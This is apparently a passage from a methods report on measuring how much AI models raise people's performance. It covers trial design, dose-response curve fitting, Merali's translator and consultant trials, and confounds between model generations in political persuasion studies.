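Here is an invented trial in which model B joins in July and is exactly as good as model A:

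| Success rate | No AI | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 10% | 25% | – |
| July–December | 20% | 35% | 35% |

B gives 15 points of uplift over its concurrent controls, the same as A. If researchers instead compare B with everyone in the control arm that year, and the two halves are the same size, the control rate falls to 15% and B's uplift rises to 20 points. A's uplift over the whole year is still 15 points, so the curve slopes upwards from A to B even though the models are equally good.

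Using all the controls gives a trial more power because it enlarges the comparison group. According to *Developing generic templates to shape the future*, the potential gain is greatest for the arms that join last. However, the earliest controls are also most out of date for those arms.

Statisticians try to keep the extra power and remove the bias by estimating the time trend. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* examines two ways to do this. One treats the trend as a straight line, and the other treats it as a series of steps, with a step whenever a treatment enters or leaves. In the invented trial, both arms that ran all year rose by 10 points from the first half to the second, so a step of 10 points removes the distortion completely.

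That works because time helped both arms equally. Time might not do so in an uplift trial, since more practice with AI helps only the people who have AI. Suppose the control rate had stayed at 10% all year while A still rose from 25% to 35%. With equal numbers of participants in every cell, the adjustment would estimate a step of 5 points, halfway between the control arm's change of 0 and A's change of 10. It would then put B's uplift 2.5 points above A's, although the two models did equally well side by side.

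*Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* warns that time trends can also bias the results if the ratio of recruits assigned to a treatment arm and the control arm changes during the trial. It describes adjusting for each period in which the ratios stayed constant. For an uplift trial, the safest main analysis uses only concurrent controls. Researchers should also keep at least one older model open to new recruits so that they can compare old and new models directly.

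### How existing trials assigned models

Most trials of dangerous tasks gave everyone in the AI arm the same model or let them choose one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares the designs of earlier trials, including a 2024 Anthropic trial with two versions of Claude 3, one trained only to be helpful, and a later trial with separate results for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with a single model.

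| Trial | Models | Who used which |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | Models from three companies, two added midway | Participants chose freely |
| Zhang and colleagues, online biology | Several, one added midway | Participants chose freely |
| Aguirre and colleagues, cyberattack | Five | Main findings combine all five |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | One | Same model for the whole AI arm |
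| *Beyond Automation*, penetration testing | One | Same model for the whole AI arm |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Two versions of Claude 3 | Three arms |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Separate result for each model |
| METR pilot, AI research | Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 | One model per group |

Anthropic's Claude 3 trial compared models that differed in refusal training, not in capability. The Claude 4 trial and METR's pilot come closest to a dose-response design, with two doses each.

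There is a good argument for letting participants choose which models to use. Zhang and colleagues point out that a real attacker could use several models and check their answers against one another, which a trial of one model would miss. If a trial is meant to measure what people can do with the AI available today, participants should have access to all of it.

But researchers can't draw a curve from a trial that lets participants choose their models freely, because the AI arm produces one average result for a mixture of models, which is only one point. In the Active Site trial, OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the text generated, Google's for 32.6% and Anthropic's for 25.7%, and participants could switch between them or use several at once. Two new models arrived in August, so even one person's dose could change during the trial. Researchers could calculate an average capability score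 for this mixture, but they would still have only one point. Participants also may not use a model that is made available to them. When Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, only 11% of participants used it.

Splitting the AI arm by the model people chose would be worse than leaving it whole. Imagine that 50 people find a task manageable and stay with a weak model, and 80% of them succeed. Another 50 get stuck and switch to a strong model, which doubles their chance of success from 20% to 40%. Comparing the two groups would still make the strong model appear to halve people's chance of success.

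### Costs and access to models

Righetti, writing for METR, compares the $1.9 million cost of the Active Site trial with the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Righetti says the main barrier to more trials is finding people who can run them.

Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a model costs little if the existing participants use it, but a new arm needs its own participants. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, that is $3,900 a person, or about $290,000 for an arm of 75 people, not counting materials and laboratory space. This is about 15% of what the original trial cost. Researchers could also divide the same number of people among more arms, but the result for each model would be less precise. Short computer tasks are much cheaper, and the LessWrong post estimates that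 testing people with each new model on about 50 one-hour tasks would cost roughly $10,000.

Even a well-funded trial can lose access to its models. Companies withdraw old versions, so a model that served as a low dose one year may be gone the next. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a good replacement because researchers can keep a copy and run exactly the same model for years. Some can also serve as fairly high doses. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. But another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released.

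The most capable models are harder to include. Sperisen and colleagues tested publicly available models instead of Mythos Preview, a model with strong offensive abilities. Anthropic was restricting access to it when they published their results in June 2026. Independent researchers can include such a model only if its developer lets them. Otherwise, their highest dose is weaker than the best existing model, and they have to extrapolate to estimate even that model's uplift.

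## Fitting a curve: professionals randomized across thirteen models

To make a projection from a trial with several models, researchers fit a curve to the average result for each model and extend it past the last one. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, fitted such curves to results from 300 translators, each given one of 13 language models or no model. Merali, an economist at Yale, ran another trial in 2025 with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The tasks were harmless office work, but a misuse trial would face the same statistical problems.

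### Three families of curve

The formulas below follow R Documentation's *Built-in dose-response models in DoseFinding*, the manual for a free program that analyses drug trials. Here d is the dose and f(d) is the average result at that dose.

The simplest choice is a straight line in the logarithm of the dose:

f(d) = a + b × log₁₀(d)

The slope, b, is the change in the result for each tenfold increase in dose, and a sets the height of the line. The line has no floor or ceiling. It also can't include the control arm, whose dose is zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The drug program avoids this by adding a small fixed number to every dose, but with training compute any such number would be arbitrary.

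A logistic curve is the S-shape that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores, with an adjustable floor and ceiling:

f(d) = E₀ + Emax / (1 + e^((ED₅₀ − d)/δ))

E₀ is the curve's floor, and Emax is the distance from the floor to the ceiling. ED₅₀ is the dose at which the result is halfway between the two, and δ sets how gradually the curve rises.

Drug researchers mostly use the Emax curve:

f(d) = E₀ + Emax × d / (ED₅₀ + d)

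Here E₀ is the result at a dose of zero, as with a placebo. The curve rises fastest at low doses and then flattens towards a ceiling of E₀ + Emax. A more flexible version raises d and ED₅₀ to a power, h, which sets how steep the middle of the curve is. With dose on a logarithmic axis, this version is exactly a logistic curve.

The Emax curve needs a true zero. Training compute has one, but the zero of a combined benchmark score is arbitrary. Moving that zero would only shift a logistic curve sideways, but it would change the shape of an Emax curve. The logistic curve is therefore the better choice for a combined score.

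The ceiling in a drug trial has a physical cause. *Maximum likelihood estimation under the Emax model* traces the formula to Archibald Hill's work on how oxygen binds to haemoglobin. Once every binding site is full, more oxygen makes no difference. Success rates and grades also have ceilings, but these depend on the task and the people doing it.

This matters a great deal for projection. Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task without AI, that no model could raise this above 70%, and that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP gets people halfway there. Researchers test three models, at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP:

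| Training compute (FLOP) | True success rate (Emax curve) | Straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (tested) | 15% | 15% |
| 10²⁵ (tested) | 40% | 40% |
| 10²⁶ (tested) | 65% | 65% |
| 10²⁷ | 69% | 89% |
| 10²⁸ | 70% | 114% |

Both curves pass exactly through all three tested results. One tenfold step beyond those results, they are 20 percentage points apart, and after another step the straight line gives an impossible value. Recruiting more participants for the same three models would not help distinguish the curves, because they agree at those three points.

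### How drug trials choose a shape

Drug researchers often don't know the curve's shape in advance either. If they try many curves after seeing the results and keep the one that fits best, they will be overconfident in it. A common remedy is MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedure and modelling). *Request for CHMP Qualification Opinion* (Bornkamp, Bretz and Pinheiro, 2013) sets out its steps for European regulators.

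Before the trial, researchers write down several plausible shapes for the curve and guess the parameters of each. They then turn each shape into a set of weights, one per arm, that add up to zero. For a straight line over four equally spaced doses, the weights are −0.67, −0.22, 0.22 and 0.67 (Koenig, Krasnozhon and colleagues, 2025, *Closed MCP‐Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control*).

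After the trial, researchers multiply each arm's average by its weight and add the products. If all four arms have a success rate of 25%, the sum is zero. If the rates are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, it is about 22 points. Researchers compare each shape's sum with the noise in the data, using a stricter threshold than usual because testing several shapes raises the chance of a false alarm. If any shapes pass, they fit those shapes to the data and either pick the best or average them.

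Evaluators could use this method almost unchanged. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014) allows "dose" to be any continuous scale that orders the arms and has interpretable differences. Fitting a curve takes at least four doses, counting the placebo. The method's developers suggest three to seven candidate shapes, because too few may leave out the true shape, while extra ones waste data.

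But passing the test shows only that results change with dose. It doesn't identify the shape. Bornkamp and colleagues work through an example with 100 patients, a placebo and four doses up to a maximum of 1. All four of their candidate shapes pass. The table gives their estimates of the dose needed for a useful improvement, along with what their fitted equations imply at the highest tested dose and at twice that dose:

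| Fitted curve | Dose needed for the improvement | Response at dose 1 | Response at dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log dose | 0.15 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Quadratic | 0.28 | 0.93 | −1.00 |
| Straight line | 0.72 | 1.05 | 1.61 |
| Exponential | 0.78 | 1.05 | 1.94 |

At the highest tested dose, the four curves predict nearly the same response. At twice that dose, one predicts that patients will do far worse than on placebo, and another predicts that they will do about twice as well as at dose 1. This example shows why MCP-Mod's developers don't recommend extrapolating with it.

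Knowing the family of curves doesn't solve the problem either. *Median effective dose of intravenous nalmefene for preventing sufentanil-induced cough in children* fitted a sigmoid Emax curve to four doses, the highest of which was 0.1 micrograms per kilogram. The fit was very close (R² = 0.988). But the estimated dose for 95% of the maximum effect lay beyond the tested range, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.114 to 1.948, a seventeenfold range.

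Drug researchers have a strong precedent for expecting a ceiling. An FDA review cites an analysis of 76 dose-ranging studies of 33 drugs, in which the Emax curve adequately described all but one drug. Nobody has a comparable record for uplift, so evaluators should include both curves that flatten and curves that don't among their candidates. The FDA review also found that statistical power was 14 percentage points lower when the true shape was not among them.

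### The translation trial

Merali recruited the 300 translators through the freelancing sites Freelancer and Fiverr. They translated from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and all had at least a year of professional experience. Each first translated a short text without any software, as a baseline measure of skill. They then translated five more, either with their assigned model or alone, for a total of 1,800 translations including the baselines. Three experienced translators graded the work on a seven-point scale. Participants earned $10 for all six texts and a $2 bonus for each text graded 6 or higher.

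Translators with access to any of the models took 414 seconds per text on average, 31% less than the 601 seconds taken by those without one. Their grades were only slightly higher, at 4.71 compared with 4.51 (p = 0.148, meaning that a difference this large would appear about 15% of the time if AI had no effect on grades). The control arm was small, with about 22 people producing 108 of the 1,500 texts.

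The dose-response results come from the other 1,392 texts, so they compare models only with other models. For each tenfold increase in training compute, translators finished 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations), and their earnings per minute rose by 16.1%. At that slope, a model with a tenth of the average compute would lead to a grade of about 4.46, slightly below what translators got with no AI. The weakest models seem to have made people faster without improving their work. Averaging over all 13 models hid these differences and made AI look nearly useless for quality.

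The 12.3% depends on the choice of curve. Merali fitted a straight line to the time in seconds and found a drop of 51 seconds per tenfold increase in compute, which is 12.3% of the average time. Merali also fitted a line to the logarithm of the time, which treats every text in proportion to its length, and this gives a saving of only 9%. The two lines differ modestly within the tested range of just over two tenfold increases, but the gap grows outside it. The line in seconds reaches zero after about eight more tenfold increases, which would mean translation takes no time, while the line in log seconds never does.

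Less skilled translators appeared to gain much more from better models. Merali split the group by how quickly people finished the baseline text. Each tenfold increase in compute saved the slower half 21.1% of their time and the faster half 4.9% (p = 0.017 for the difference).

However, Merali seems to have divided both halves' savings by the same overall average time. The regression table implies that the slower half averaged roughly 600 seconds per text and saved 89, while the faster half averaged roughly 234 and saved 23. These savings are about 15% and 10% of each half's own time, so slower translators still saved a larger share, but only by a factor of one and a half.

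Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without AI. AI shrank the productivity gap between more and less educated participants from 0.548 standard deviations to 0.139. This also suggests that novices and experts may have different curves, and that a misuse trial should fit them separately. It doesn't show that novices would gain more on a dangerous task, where nearly all of them might fail with every model.

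### The trial with consultants, analysts and managers

The 2025 trial used nine longer and more varied tasks, three for each profession, which took between 20 and 60 minutes. In one, data analysts assessed whether an online grocer should adopt a new checkout page. In another, consultants advised a cosmetics company on how to respond to a viral complaint. Participants had access to the models through a plain chat, without tools. The trial's registration, in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), also lists solicitors and software engineers, but the published results cover only the other three professions.

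According to *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali's summary on the forum LessWrong, each year of progress in frontier models cut the time per task by roughly 8% (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 15%, p ≈ 0.04). Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by about 6%, but the interval runs from a 16% reduction to a 6% increase (p = 0.31), so the trial doesn't establish that people worked faster with models trained on more compute.

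The 6% estimate is still compatible with the 9% from the translation trial's logarithmic fit, because it is imprecise. The consultants, analysts and managers completed only 316 tasks with AI, and tasks that take up to an hour vary more than ten-minute translations.

Merali's results give little sign that "agentic" tasks, which involved steps such as looking up figures in long documents or building a chart, have a different curve from self-contained tasks. Merali reports that progress helped less on agentic tasks, where the time fell by 4.8% a year, against 10.7% on self-contained ones. With the full set of statistical controls, though, the figures are 9.6% and 10.5%.

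### Splitting progress into compute and algorithms

Merali estimated how much of the yearly progress came from extra compute and how much from better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, where small numbers are close to percentages, the calculation goes like this:

1. Task time fell by 0.0069 a month, or 0.083 a year.
2. Compute grew 6.1-fold a year, which is 0.785 of a tenfold step. Each tenfold step cut task time by 0.0608, so compute accounts for 0.785 × 0.0608 = 0.048 a year.
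3. The remaining 0.035 a year is progress in algorithms, a category that also takes in post-training, software and anything else that improved.

Merali's summary puts the shares at 56% for compute and 44% for algorithms, though these rounded figures give 58% and 42%. The precision is an illusion. This is the same calculation with the compute slope at each end of its confidence interval, and the yearly total treated as if it were exact:

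| Effect of tenfold compute on log time | Yearly saving from compute | Yearly saving left for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| +0.055 (people get slower) | −0.043 | 0.126 |
| −0.061 (Merali's estimate) | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| −0.177 (people get much faster) | 0.139 | −0.056 |

Compute's share of the improvement could be anything from about −50% to 170%. The data therefore don't rule out that extra compute slowed people down, or that algorithms got worse, with the other factor producing all of the improvement.

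Models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so the slope of a line fitted to compute alone includes some of the improvement that came from algorithms. A larger trial would narrow this range but would not remove that bias. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to put compute and release date into the same regression and include models for which the two don't rise together, such as a recent small model and an old large one.

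### Whether the no-AI arm tilts the trend

The yearly figure of 8% is also flawed, because the regression that produced it almost certainly includes people working without AI. The tables for compute are labeled "AI users only" and contain 316 tasks. The table for time taken by release date isn't labeled that way and contains 473. The standard errors elsewhere imply that about a third of all tasks, or roughly 160, came from the control arm, which accounts for the difference.

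People who worked without AI need an assigned release date to be included in the fit. The scale counts months from November 2022, and month zero is the obvious value. The fitted line for earnings supports this choice, since it starts at $0.94 a minute, close to the $0.98 that people without AI earned.

An invented trial shows the problem with this coding. Participants are split equally among three arms, and they take 100 minutes without AI and 90 minutes with either of two models, one released in month 12 and the other in month 24. If the researchers code "no AI" as month 0, the fitted line falls by 5 minutes a year. This looks like a trend of improving AI, but it comes entirely from the benefit of having any AI, since the newer model is no better than the older one.

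Merali's grades suggest that something like this happened. On the self-contained tasks, grades rose with release date by 0.032 points a month, a highly statistically significant trend that adds up to 0.8 points over 25 months. People with AI scored 0.82 points higher than people without it, but among AI users alone, grades didn't rise with compute. Newer models might have improved people's work for reasons unrelated to compute, but more likely the line slopes upward because the control arm's lower grades are at its left end.

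It is unclear how much of the 8% this explains. AI users were only about 6% faster than the control arm on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Merali could answer this by publishing the trend over time for AI users alone, which is not in any of the tables. The translation trial doesn't have this problem because its slopes exclude the control arm.

### Better models, the same grades

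In the 2025 trial, Merali had 11 of the models do the self-contained tasks without human help, and experts graded the 109 answers by the same standard as the participants' work. The models' grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The best models averaged more than 6 out of 7, while people working alone averaged 3.52.

People working with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. They improved on the weakest models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 on their own, but made the work of the strongest models worse, which scored 5 to 6 or higher on their own. Merali attributes this to users pulling the work back towards their own standard, which caps the gains however good the tool is. People can improve a draft that is a little better than their own, but not one that is far better.

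The flat line is uncertain. It is based on 167 tasks, and its slope is −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.27. That interval excludes 0.51, the slope for the models on their own, so people gained less from better models than the models themselves gained. But it includes 0.25, the slope Merali found for translators, so the two trials' results on quality may be consistent.

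Pay could also have flattened the curve. Participants earned a fixed amount for an adequate answer and a bonus for a grade of 5 or more, so they had no financial reason to turn a 5 into a 7. But this doesn't explain why the average grade was 4.35, which is below the bonus threshold. A participant who had one of the strongest models and cared only about money should have submitted its answer unchanged and collected the bonus. Either participants couldn't tell that the model's answer was better than their own, or they never got an answer that good.

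The chat window makes the second possibility plausible. Participants had to decide what to paste into it, and someone in a hurry might have pasted only part of the brief and received an incomplete answer. An agent that can open the files itself avoids this. The tasks were also short, so participants had little time to learn what a strong model could do. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, a related experiment on self-study, Anand and Idan (2026) found that gains depended on people's ability to draw out, filter and check a model's answers. People who were poor at this gained little or even did worse. Prior knowledge and university grades did not predict who would benefit.

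Researchers could use the chat logs to tell these explanations apart. If participants received excellent answers and then made them worse, Merali is right about the cap. If the answers in the logs are mediocre, the problem is how people asked, and better software or a few weeks of practice could make the flat curve rise.

### The ten-year projections

Merali used both trials to project the effect of AI on the US economy over the next decade. The method comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by labour's share of costs (57%) and the average productivity gain on those tasks. Acemoglu took a gain of 27% from earlier studies and assumed that using AI would be profitable in 23% of cases. Merali raised that 23% to 100% because language models are cheap to run. That change alone more than quadruples the projected effect, before any dose-response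 curve is applied.

The 2024 projection assumes that companies will sell models trained with 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030. The largest models in the translation trial used around 10²⁵ FLOP, so Merali took a line fitted to just over two orders of magnitude of compute and extended it by another five. The extended line gives an average productivity gain of 61% and growth of 6.9% over the decade. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so compute seems to be growing far more slowly than forecast, although better algorithms have partly compensated.

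The 2025 projection drops compute and extends the yearly trend. It starts from an estimate that people with AI earned 81% more per minute than people without it. Task time then shrinks by 8% a year for five years, the midpoint of the decade, which raises the gain to 175%:

1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.75

Multiplying by 19.9% and 57% gives growth of about 20%.

The starting figure looks too high. Merali appears to have divided a gain of $0.558 a minute by $0.686, the constant in a regression with controls, which represents one reference category of worker and task. The control arm's average was $0.982. Comparing the two arms directly gives a premium of 50%, which lowers the projection from 20% to about 14%.

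The trend adds much more uncertainty. Even with Merali's starting figure, the projection ranges from 10% to 35% across the confidence interval for the yearly saving, before any correction for the control arm's place in the regression. The calculation also assumes that the saving never levels off. At 8% a year, a one-hour task would take 26 minutes after ten years and 11 minutes after twenty, including the time needed to read the brief. An Emax curve could fit the same three years of models and level off well before that.

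## Separating capability from other differences between model generations

Merali couldn't tell how much of the yearly improvement came from more compute and how much from better algorithms, because newer models tended to have both. Every dose-response curve has a broader version of this problem, because new models differ from old ones in many ways besides capability. Some of these differences, called generation confounds, change how well people do with the models.

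### What changes along with capability

Post-training is probably the hardest difference to separate from capability. Developers revise it with every release and sometimes in between, and it changes a model's skills as well as habits such as how long its answers are and how readily it refuses. Refusal rates don't consistently rise or fall with capability. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalization. GPT and Claude models had improved and almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

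Refusals can even make a curve slope downward, so that a more capable model appears to help less than an older one. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI, 30% with an old model and 40% with a new one, provided the model answers. If the new model refuses to help half its users, and they do no better than people without AI, its arm has a success rate of 25%, below the old model's 30%.

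Newer models also tend to come with more tools, such as web search or code execution, and a longer context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). A long context matters to someone who works on one project for weeks. Researchers can give every arm the same tools and interface, but they can't give an old model a longer context than its developer designed it for.

Users also change between model generations. Running all the arms at once gives every model equally experienced users, but those users learned their habits on recent models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that older models perform worse on badly written prompts, so someone used to a 2026 model may get less from an old one than its original users did. That would make the curve too steep. Future users will also have had more practice than today's participants, which is a further problem for projections.

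Whether a difference counts as a confound depends on the capability scale. If the scale is compute, all of post-training is a confound, because it changes people's results without changing the model's position on the scale. A combined benchmark score already includes much of what post-training adds to a model's skills, so the main remaining confounds are its other effects, such as longer answers or more refusals. This is a good reason to prefer a combined score.

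### Randomizing people but not models

If researchers assign people to models at random and people do better with model B than with model A, then B caused the difference, but not necessarily because it is more capable. Assigning pupils to schools at random would show which schools teach best, but not whether they succeed because of small classes, good teachers or something else. Likewise, a trial that randomly assigns thousands of participants to 13 models is still only an observational study of the models.

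Suppose uplift depends on a model's capability, C, and on one other property, P, such as how clearly it explains things:

uplift = a + b × C + g × P

If P rises by k for each unit of C, a line fitted to capability alone has a slope of b + g × k. For example, if each step up in capability adds 5 points of uplift and the clearer explanations that come with it add 3, the fitted slope is 8 points per step.

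The 8-point figure may still be the right one for forecasting, because the next model will also add 8 points if developers keep improving explanations as fast as capability. But a company might make its next model more capable by letting it reason for longer, without making its explanations any clearer. That step would add only 5 points, so the forecast would be too high.

### Messages written by 24 models

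Trials of political persuasion show how large the other differences can be. In these trials the model tries to persuade the participants itself, and the result is how far their opinions move on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. The participants are the audience, so this isn't uplift in the usual sense. But it removes one confound, because the result doesn't depend on how skilfully someone uses the model.

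In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten US policy issues. They then surveyed 25,982 American adults, most of whom first read a message from a model or a human. To keep post-training from distorting the comparison, they took open models that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned them all on the same set of instructions. They also included two closed models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

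A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. Each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added 1.26 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.87, or 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in size.

The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), describes the same pattern as diminishing returns, in the sense that each further 2.9 points requires ten times as many parameters. The line doesn't flatten on a logarithmic axis, and adding a bend to it didn't improve the fit.

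Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless expected an "imminent ceiling", for a separate reason. They scored the messages on task completion, meaning whether they were readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, the effect of model size was no longer statistically significant. The leading models already had perfect scores, so larger models seemed to have little room to improve. The argument is plausible for short messages but not conclusive. Larger models almost always scored higher, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of task completion with 24 models.

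### Conversations with 19 models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, in which people talked with the model instead of reading one message. The trial recruited 76,977 British adults and used 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers gave twelve open models identical post-training, while the other seven models had their developers' post-training. The researchers fitted straight lines against the logarithm of training compute, after checking that a more flexible curve did not predict significantly better.

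| Models | Points gained per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Models trained on more compute were clearly more persuasive when post-training was held constant. But the trial found no reliable trend among the developers' own versions, which are the ones people use.

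Differences in post-training are a likely reason, but there are others. Seven models is a small sample, and their compute covers a narrower range. The compute figures for the closed models are also outsiders' estimates. The GPT-4.5 estimate is based on industry insiders' suggestion that it took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Random errors in compute estimates tend to flatten the fitted line. This is much less of a problem for the open models because their developers publish the models' size and the amount of training text.

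The best evidence that post-training matters comes from two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, that are thought to be equal in scale. These are the four closed models in the last of the trial's three studies:

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.76 |
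| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 beta | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.05 |

The effects in the table are relative to the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two GPT-4o versions directly and found a gap of 3.50 points.

A gap that large can reverse the direction of a trend. A straight line fitted to the August version of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 rises by 0.7 points for each tenfold increase in compute. With the March version of GPT-4o instead, the line falls by 2.4 points. A researcher who tested only one version of GPT-4o, perhaps the one available that month, could not have noticed this reversal.

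The newer GPT-4o seems to have persuaded people partly by giving them more information. When told to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across all the developers' models, the number of claims accounted for 75% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness. The share of claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one.

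Small models can gain even more from the right post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of an open model with 8 billion parameters. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o, which used about 50 times as much training compute.

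### The projection, and newer models

Hackenburg and colleagues extended the trend line for all models past the early-2025 frontier to project that ten times the compute would add 1.59 points of persuasion and a hundred times would add 3.19. Both figures are smaller than the 3.50-point gap between the GPT-4o versions, so they concluded that future gains are more likely to come from post-training than from scale. UK AISI, the government institute that helped run the trial, expects much the same.

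The conclusion is reasonable for a tenfold increase in compute but less certain for a hundredfold increase. With the slope from identically post-trained models, a hundredfold increase adds 3.66 points, slightly more than the gap between the GPT-4o versions. With the slope from the developers' own models, it adds only 0.64, with an interval from −2.4 to 3.7. The conclusion also relies on comparing an average effect of compute with the largest effect of developers' post-training that the trial found.

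Two trials published in 2026 used newer models. Neither fitted persuasion against compute, so they test the projection only indirectly.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders such as champion debaters. In the first two of its four experiments, the AI models moved opinion by 13.9 points on average. This is 2.1 points more than the best model in the table above, but the two trials used different methods, so they don't show whether models have become more persuasive since early 2025. In the new trial, the models were always told to argue with facts and evidence, while the older figure averages over eight different instructions. In the 2025 trial, the facts-and-evidence instruction added 2.3 points compared with simply telling the model to be persuasive.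 In the new trial, the debaters also chose the issues, and the control group was different.

Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in these experiments. If it took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, like most Claude models of 2026, it used less than a quarter of the compute estimated for Grok-3. In that case, it became this persuasive without anything close to the tenfold increase in compute that the projection describes.

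The same trial tested how much the models' effect depends on the length and speed of their replies. The AI models normally answered almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, their effect fell by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

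Here is that result beside others from the 2025 trial. The points come from different people and issues, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, from the fitted line | +1.6 |
| A hundred times the compute, from the fitted line | +3.2 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4o | +2.9 |
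| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 |
| Limiting replies to human length and speed | −4.2 |

A developer could make any of the last four changes without training a bigger model. If newer models also happened to give longer answers or have a better interface, a fitted curve's estimate of the effect of capability would include the gain from those changes.

Giving every model the same instructions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models in August 2025 and four in November, with 19,145 participants altogether. They tested every model with two instructions, assigning participants at random to one or the other. One was a plain instruction to persuade, and the other was the instruction to use information that had worked best in the 2025 trial.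 The November results, in percentage points of support gained, were:

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranked first with one instruction and last with the other. The standard errors are 2 to 5 points, so the exact order is uncertain. But GPT-4.1 had a similar drop in the August trial, from 17.1 points to 12.7.

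Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability made models substantially more persuasive, and their data offer some support for this. Grok 4 was tested in both rounds, so it can serve as a baseline for comparing them. Averaged over the two issues, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.4 points in August to 6.9 in November, when a newer Claude was tested. GPT went from 0.4 points behind Grok to 3.8 ahead, and Gemini's lead over Grok grew from 1.8 to 2.9.

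But in August the chatbot argued for the same side with everyone who discussed an issue, while in November it always argued against the participant's existing view. Linking the two rounds through Grok works only if this change affected all the models equally. Individual estimates also have standard errors of 1 to 5 points, large enough to produce shifts of this size by chance. The developers' ranking barely changed with the newer generation, with Claude first in both rounds and Grok at or near the bottom.

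### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to give a set of open models identical post-training, as researchers did in the first two persuasion trials. This isn't available for closed models, and it doesn't equalize pretraining. In the 2025 trial, the Llama models were pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and the Qwen models on 2.4 to 4 trillion. The 2024 trial adjusted for model family to check for this kind of problem, and the effect of size remained.

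A worse limitation is that light, uniform post-training leaves out much of what now makes models capable, such as the reinforcement learning behind much of o3's lead over GPT-4o. A curve fitted to identically post-trained models may therefore avoid this confound but still be a poor guide to the models people will use.

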